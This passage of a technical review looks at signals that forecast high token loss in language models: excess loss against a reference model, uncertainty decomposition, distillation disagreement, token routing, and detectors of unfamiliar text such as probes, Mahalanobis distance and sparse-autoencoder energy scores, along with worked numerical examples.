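Both models are predicting text from the same true distribution, so their unavoidable losses are equal on average. Average excess loss is therefore the avoidable loss of the model in training minus that of the reference model. This makes it a lower limit on the avoidable loss of the model in training, and the limit is close only if the reference model is good.

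Suppose the model in training has a loss of 2.30 on each of three tokens. On the colour of the door, the reference model's loss is also 2.30, so the excess is 0. On "Sweden", the reference model gives a probability of 0.95, so the excess is 2.25. On the wrong target "Baltimore", it gives 0.02, so the excess is −1.61. Selecting tokens with high excess loss therefore keeps the missing fact and drops both the open choice and the error in the data. A large negative excess can also reveal that the reference model is confidently wrong. If it had given "Sweden" a probability of only 0.001, the excess would be −4.61.

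Lin and colleagues first examined how token losses change during training. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and repeatedly measured its losses on about 320,000 validation tokens:

| Loss over the course of training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
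| Stayed high | 11% |

*Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need* suggests that the tokens whose loss stayed high during training probably had high aleatoric uncertainty. That is plausible for many of them, but some may have stayed hard because the model was too small to learn the pattern. The 12% of tokens whose loss rose are clearer evidence that high loss can be avoidable, since an earlier version of the same model had predicted them well. Many tokens' losses also fluctuated, so a token's category partly depends on when researchers measure its loss.

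In the main experiment, the reference model started from the same base model and was trained on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text. It therefore represented the desired kind of text more than the true distribution of text. Training only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss raised TinyLlama's average score on mathematical tests to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. Mistral-7B, with 70% of tokens selected, scored 66.2%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training. These gains show that tokens with high excess loss are useful for learning mathematics, but not that the loss on the other tokens was unavoidable.

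### Raw loss as a sign of missing knowledge

Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, argue that no reference model is needed, because a token's raw loss is already a good proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They compared loss with an estimate from Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs the same model many times with different random parts switched off. The estimate divides uncertainty in two:

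- The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual runs.
- The epistemic part is the entropy of their averaged distribution, minus that average entropy.

If one run gives "Sweden" a probability of 1 and another gives "Finland" a probability of 1, each has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If both runs give each country 0.5, the average still has an entropy of 0.69, but all the uncertainty is aleatoric. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the same standard decomposition for reasoning models, but approximates the epistemic part in a way that needs less compute.

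Liu and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate correlated more strongly with loss than with output entropy, while the aleatoric estimate correlated more strongly with entropy. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on only a quarter of the tokens, chosen by loss, by entropy, by excess loss or at random. Only choosing by loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. But it caused overfitting and worsened results on other tasks. To prevent this, they had to train the model to imitate an ordinarily fine-tuned version of itself on the remaining tokens.

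This evidence doesn't contradict the three equal-loss cases, because a correlation over many tokens allows many exceptions. Fine-tuning may also support the claim more strongly than most settings would, because the tokens with high epistemic uncertainty at first included structural ones, such as the marker that ends a turn, which any model can learn quickly. In ordinary text, names and places where many different words would fit probably cause more of the high losses.

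The dropout estimate can also count avoidable loss as aleatoric, because all the runs come from one trained network and can lack the same knowledge. If every run spreads its probability evenly over the same ten countries, the runs agree and the method counts the whole 2.30 nats as aleatoric, although all of it is avoidable. A correlation with this estimate is therefore limited evidence about missing knowledge.

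### Confident errors

Entropy can't show when a model is confidently wrong. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student writes an answer, and at each position the researchers record its entropy and the divergence between its distribution and the teacher's.

| Student's entropy | Divergence from teacher | Share of positions |
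|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | about 40–47% |
| Low | High | 3–15% |
| High | Low or high | 40–52% |

At positions with low entropy and high divergence, the student is confident and the teacher disagrees. Any score based on entropy alone rates these positions about the same as those where the student is confident and right. Tail probability has nearly the same limitation, because it is also low when entropy is low.

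Xu and colleagues combine the two quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − (1 − entropy) × (1 − divergence)

A position with an entropy of 0.05 scores 0.81 if its divergence is 0.8 and 0.07 if its divergence is 0.02. Selecting training tokens by this score gave better results on mathematical problems than selecting by entropy alone. Training only on confident disagreements, which made up fewer than 10% of all tokens, nearly matched training on every token.

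The comparison with a teacher also helps separate systematic errors from bad luck. A calibrated model that assigns 99% probability to its top guess will be wrong once in a hundred such cases, and those misses don't show that its probabilities were wrong. Strong disagreement from a teacher before the next token arrives is better evidence of an error. But *TIP* treats the teacher as right, so it has the same weakness as labels from a larger model. The improved test scores suggest that the teachers were usually worth following on these problems, but they don't show that every disagreement was the student's mistake.

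### What a token router predicts

A system that passes hard tokens to a larger model should use that model only where it can help. *R2R*, which routes tokens between a 1.5-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model, therefore predicts whether the small model's choice of token would change the meaning or logic of the sentence, and its labels record this instead of loss.

To make the labels, the developers had the large model write a solution and the small model predict each of its tokens. The two models' top guesses agreed on 89.2% of the tokens. Where they differed, the large model continued from each choice to the end of the sentence, and a third model with 72 billion parameters compared the two versions. A difference such as "let us" instead of "let's" was usually neutral, but if the small model's choice led to a different calculation, the token was labeled divergent.

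Only 4.9% of all tokens were divergent, so more than half of the disagreements were neutral. The share of divergent tokens ranged from 2.8% in mathematics to 9.7% in general questions. Rare tokens were more likely to diverge, which is why the router's inputs include the small model's chosen token.

These labels don't require a true next token, but they depend on the large model and the judge. If the large model makes a mistake, the router learns to follow it. *R2R* also describes an alternative, CITER, which trains its token router by reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer. This avoids judging each sentence separately, but training requires generating complete answers, which takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long.

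*R2R* also trained a router to predict every disagreement, including neutral ones. This router sent more tokens to the large model than the one trained only on divergent tokens (14.4% against 12.4%), but the system's accuracy on AIME problems was lower (40% against 55%). The large model alone scored 57%. Because calls to the large model were limited, using them on harmless differences in wording left fewer for the tokens that changed the answer.

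## Whether the signals hold on unfamiliar text

A forecaster of high loss would be especially useful on text unlike its training text, because the language model may do badly there too. But much of the research on unfamiliar text tests how well methods recognise that the text is unfamiliar, which is a different ability from predicting high loss.

### High loss and unfamiliarity

Unfamiliar text can be easy to predict, and familiar text can be hard. For a model trained on novels, the four possible combinations look like this:

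| Text | Unfamiliar? | High loss? |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated fifty times | yes | rarely, after the first copies |
| "Philippa" in an ordinary chapter | no | yes |
| Letters in random order | yes | mostly |
| The last letters of a long, common word | no | rarely |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the same distinction for classifiers. A monitor that rejects all unfamiliar inputs also rejects those the classifier would get right, and it accepts familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises researchers who justify a detector by the need to catch wrong predictions but test only whether it detects a shift in the data. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), recent studies show that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar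 inputs generally do poorly at detecting wrong predictions.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on uncertainty wrongly treat high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar input, and that methods based on hidden features do the same with distance between features. They find that the problem remains with larger models, more data or a combination of the two approaches.

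Loose use of the term "out of distribution" adds to the difficulty. An online post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, applies it to the word "somewhat" in the phrase "in a galaxy somewhat far away". The word is surprising there, but the phrase is ordinary English, so in this report's terms "somewhat" is a high-loss token in familiar text.

### The shift experiments in DOWSING

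daviskeene tested both targets on the same byte-level Shakespeare model. For the shift experiments, the ordinary tokens came from Shakespeare and the unfamiliar ones from five "families" of text: Python code, modern prose, repeated text, Shakespeare with the words shuffled, and Shakespeare with the characters shuffled. The label depended only on where a token came from. A byte of Python counted as unfamiliar even if the model had predicted it with near certainty.

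In the first experiment, daviskeene trained probes on examples from all five families and tested them on other examples from the same families. The layer-5 probe had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.566 for output entropy, and the trained probes beat entropy at every layer.

The test probably overstates how well the probe recognises unfamiliar text. daviskeene made the Python, prose and repetition sets by repeating short templates, and lists removing duplicate windows between the training and test sets as a next step. The probe may therefore have recognised particular passages.

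Entropy was also at a disadvantage, because low entropy can indicate one kind of shift and high entropy another. If the families are equally large, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate families, since each family is ranked against the same Shakespeare tokens. The project's README doesn't give these separate figures, but an invented set shows what could lie behind 0.566:

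| Family | Invented AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|
| Repeated text | 0.15 |
| Modern prose | 0.55 |
| Python code | 0.60 |
| Shuffled words | 0.70 |
| Shuffled characters | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 |

In this example, entropy separates repeated text from Shakespeare very well, but in the wrong direction. A fitted rule that flagged both unusually low and unusually high entropy would do better than the raw entropy score. The probe was trained on labelled examples, so it could learn a different cue for each family, within the limits of a weighted sum.

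In a stricter second experiment, daviskeene trained the probe on four families and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each family. The probe beat entropy on four of the five, but not on shuffled characters. One plausible reason is that the other four families consist mostly of correctly spelled words, so the probe was never trained on hidden states from scrambled spelling. Entropy may also predict high loss well on this family, since random letters should make even a poor model uncertain.

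### Mahalanobis distance

On the hardest unseen families, daviskeene found that a simpler detector did better than the probe. It uses no examples of unfamiliar text at all. It measures how far a hidden state is from those of ordinary text, using a distance named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and store the hidden states of one layer.
2. Compute their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.
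3. For a new hidden state h, subtract the mean to get h − μ.
4. Compute the distance, which counts a deviation as large if ordinary text rarely deviates in that direction:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. On ordinary text, each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean. But their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because ordinary text often produces points like the first and very rarely points like the second.

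The same example shows how a probe can miss a new kind of shift. If every shift in the training data moves the hidden states towards (3, 3), a linear probe learns to add the two numbers and flag high sums. A new shift that moves the states to (2, −2) leaves the sum at 0, so the probe does not flag them. Mahalanobis distance responds to unusual movement in any direction, and it is 8.94 for these states, compared with 3.08 for the known shift.

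This explanation is sensible, but the README gives no AUROCs for the Mahalanobis detector. It describes the successful version as using early layers but doesn't explain how daviskeene chose them. If the choice depended on scores for the held-out families, the detector relied partly on labels after all. Like the high-loss result, the comparison also comes from a single trained model.

None of these shift experiments tested whether a detector forecasts loss. Even a perfect shift detector can be a bad forecaster. Suppose it gives every unfamiliar token a score of 1 and every Shakespeare token a score of 0, and that 20% of the Shakespeare tokens are high-loss. These are its AUROCs for high loss on two equal mixtures:

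| Unfamiliar half of the mixture | High-loss share in that half | AUROC for shift | AUROC for high loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | 5% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled characters | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The shares are invented, but they show that the same detector can look useful on one unfamiliar text and worse than guessing on another. The detector gives every token within a half the same score, so its AUROC within each half is 0.5.

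### Distances that point the wrong way

A Mahalanobis detector relies on unfamiliar inputs being farther from the reference than familiar ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found cases where they were closer. The task was to detect which group a whole text belonged to, for instance toxic messages among ordinary ones, rather than to predict token loss. Saghir fitted the distance only on normal examples, and used nine features instead of raw hidden states. These features summarise how the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B change between layers and vary across tokens.

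The table shows AUROCs on held-out texts, with the groups matched for length. In the first column, a larger distance always counts as more unusual. In the second, a separate set of labelled examples determines whether larger or smaller distances count as unusual.

| Group to detect | Larger distance fixed as unusual | Direction chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.457 | 0.543 |
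| Jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Spam | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Mean | 0.575 | 0.625 |

For toxic messages and hate speech, the distance ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The nine features were still informative, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples of both groups reached 0.656 and 0.644.

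The reversal occurs because the average squared distance of a group has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre from the reference + spread of the group around its centre

If a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal texts, the average squared distance of those texts from the mean is 0 + 1 = 1. For another group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared distance from the normal mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second group's centre is farther away, but its members are closer on average because they vary less. Saghir measured this pattern in the real data for toxic messages, where the farther centre added 0.73 to the average squared distance and the tighter spread reduced it by 2.44.

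To test the explanation, Saghir stretched or shrank each unusual group around its centre until its spread matched that of the normal texts. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic messages and from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech. It fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, whose larger spread had helped detection. Spread therefore affects the ranking, but equalising it does not always improve detection, and it requires knowing which texts belong to which group.

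On its own, the 0.457 for toxic messages is not clearly below chance. Two further tests, with choices fixed in advance, give stronger evidence of below-chance performance. The distance scored 0.467 on toxic online comments (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487) and 0.435 on ironic tweets (0.396 to 0.474). But in ten other comparisons that Saghir examined afterwards, five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5, five were inconclusive, and none was clearly below 0.5.

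Toxic messages are also a milder shift than shuffled characters. Saghir's groups differ from the chosen reference, but a model trained on web text has probably seen many texts like them. Distance may therefore still work well for DOWSING's scrambled text. The distance signal is more likely to reverse on repeated text, because the same few contexts recur and could produce a tight cluster of hidden states. This is a guess, which separate AUROCs for each family would test.

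### The sparse-autoencoder energy score

A sparse autoencoder should rebuild hidden states less well on text unlike its training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, turned this into an "energy score":

energy = (reconstruction error ÷ its median on training text) + Σ z ln((1 − p) / p)

The sum runs over all features, where z is the feature's strength and p is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 times its strength, while one active on half of them adds nothing. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state poorly or uses rare features to reconstruct it.

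They trained a small character-level model of 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories without typos. They then introduced typos into a chosen share of the words and predicted whether a sample was clean or altered, using the average score over its tokens. The figures are AUROCs:

| Signal | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
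| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score had the largest advantage where the shift was mild. It also measured something different from entropy, since the two had a correlation of only 0.09 at the lower typo rate. The score also rose with changes of style, from a mean of 528 on TinyStories to 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

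To link energy to loss, Suresh and colleagues sorted samples with typos by energy into ten equal groups, further trained a copy of the model on each group, and measured each copy's average loss on other text with typos. Copies trained on high-energy samples ended with a loss about 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-energy group. The largest reduction was 1.9% when the samples were sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when they were sorted by entropy. These results show which samples are useful for training, but they are not direct evidence of which tokens the original model would predict badly.

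When 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions had typos, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU test fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features also rose with the share of typos. Typos could cause both changes, so these results don't show that the number of active features predicts which questions the model will get wrong.

Researchers could easily turn the energy score into a loss forecaster by using the score at each position instead of the average over a sample. They could then compute its AUROC for high-loss labels on the next token, separately for the clean and altered stories.

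### Predicting wrong answers in new settings

Detectors of wrong answers are closer in purpose to loss forecasters than shift detectors are, although their labels apply to whole answers rather than single tokens. Several studies have tested whether these detectors transfer.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) predicted whether human annotators had found a hallucination in an answer. They used RAGTruth, which covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers but only about half of the others. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activity, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending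 on the version.

Hidden states made this shortcut easy to learn. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe could recognise those prompts perfectly. A logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.795 on all of RAGTruth. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, a different set of questions, it scored 0.514, and the other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

A loss probe trained on several kinds of text could also score higher by telling them apart. If Python has more high-loss tokens than Shakespeare at a frozen cut-off, recognising Python can raise the probe's AUROC on the mixture without improving how it ranks tokens within either text.

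Other results on transfer are mixed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes for reasoning errors trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a test of commonsense questions. Probes trained on ARC itself scored 0.63 to 0.69, so ARC was a hard target, but the mathematics probes also missed some of the information available. *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports more positive results for probes that separate true statements from false ones. On unfamiliar data sets, 36% of the methods it tested reached over 80% of the accuracy achieved by training on those data sets directly.

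*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared hidden states with output confidence when the programming language changed. Two models wrote programs in Python, C++ and Java, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers predicted both whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict was right.

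They compared the model's confidence in its answer with an ordinary linear probe and with a probe on a "causal subspace". To find this subspace, they searched for six directions in the hidden state that controlled the verdict, so that copying the values along these directions from one example to another would also copy the "Yes" or "No". The first number in each cell is the average AUROC in the training language, and the second is the average in a new one:

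| Target and model | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe on causal subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss-20b | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.713 → 0.646 |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
| Program, gpt-oss-20b | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

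Confidence's score barely changed on unfamiliar text, while the ordinary probes' scores fell by 0.09 to 0.17. The probes started so far ahead that their average was usually still higher, though they lost their lead on gpt-oss's programs. The causal subspace held up clearly better only on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Random six-dimensional subspaces did much worse on those verdicts, so the small number of dimensions can't explain the causal subspace's success.

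The change of language was a fairly easy test, because the programming problems were of the same kind in all three languages. When Campos and colleagues trained the ordinary probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on the LiveCodeBench benchmark and tested it on BigCodeBench, the AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480. Confidence scored 0.552 on BigCodeBench. Predictions of program correctness transferred better, largely because the signals identified problems that were hard for the models. When the comparison was limited to programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64.

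### The missing experiment

No experiment described here trains a forecaster of token loss on one kind of text and tests it on others using the same loss threshold, but two come close. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on Wikipedia that kept AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.9 on other text when LLaMA 7B was the small model, but the probes predicted a larger model's confidence on a selected, balanced set of tokens. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) trained a predictor of token errors on general web text, tested it on other domains, including mathematics and code, and described the drop in quality as "not severe". However, its language model is a diffusion model, which can use context on both sides to fill in masked tokens, and its labels mark errors instead of loss above a threshold.

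The missing experiment would have five steps:

1. Fit a loss cut-off and train a probe on one kind of text, such as Shakespeare or Wikipedia.
2. Choose an alarm threshold for the probe on separate text of the same kind, then freeze the language model, the probe and both thresholds.
3. Run everything on several other collections of real text, with no passages shared between training and test sets.
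4. Within each collection, compare the probe with entropy, tail probability, the average loss on recent tokens, and Mahalanobis distance.
5. Train a second probe on part of each new collection and test it on the rest.

Step 4 keeps the collections separate so that a signal can't score well just by tracking the kind of text. It also has to include the output signals every time, because a probe may work on unfamiliar text only because it tracks the model's confidence. Carmichael found that controlling for top probability and the length of the hidden-state vector removed 57.7% of the raw probe signal on average across 13 models.

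Step 5 is needed because high-loss tokens are harder to predict in some texts than in others. Suppose the Shakespeare probe's score falls from 0.78 on Shakespeare to 0.65 on Python. If a probe trained on Python reaches 0.66 there, nearly all the useful information transferred. If it reaches 0.85, the Shakespeare probe learned cues that don't carry over to Python.

The alarm threshold needs a separate test because AUROC stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. If all the probe's scores on Python code were above the threshold, the probe would flag every token, even if it ranked them perfectly. The results should therefore include the share of high-loss tokens caught and the share of ordinary tokens wrongly flagged.

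Gollakota and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect probes to forecast less well on unfamiliar text. A probe beats the model's own estimate of its loss by learning where that estimate is wrong, and the errors may differ on new text. Suppose the Shakespeare model gives too little tail probability after a blank line, where a new speaker's name begins, so the probe learns to raise its forecast there. If the model gives too much tail probability after blank lines in Python, the same correction makes the forecast worse. Tail probability has no learned correction, so it could forecast better than the probe on Python even if it did worse on Shakespeare.
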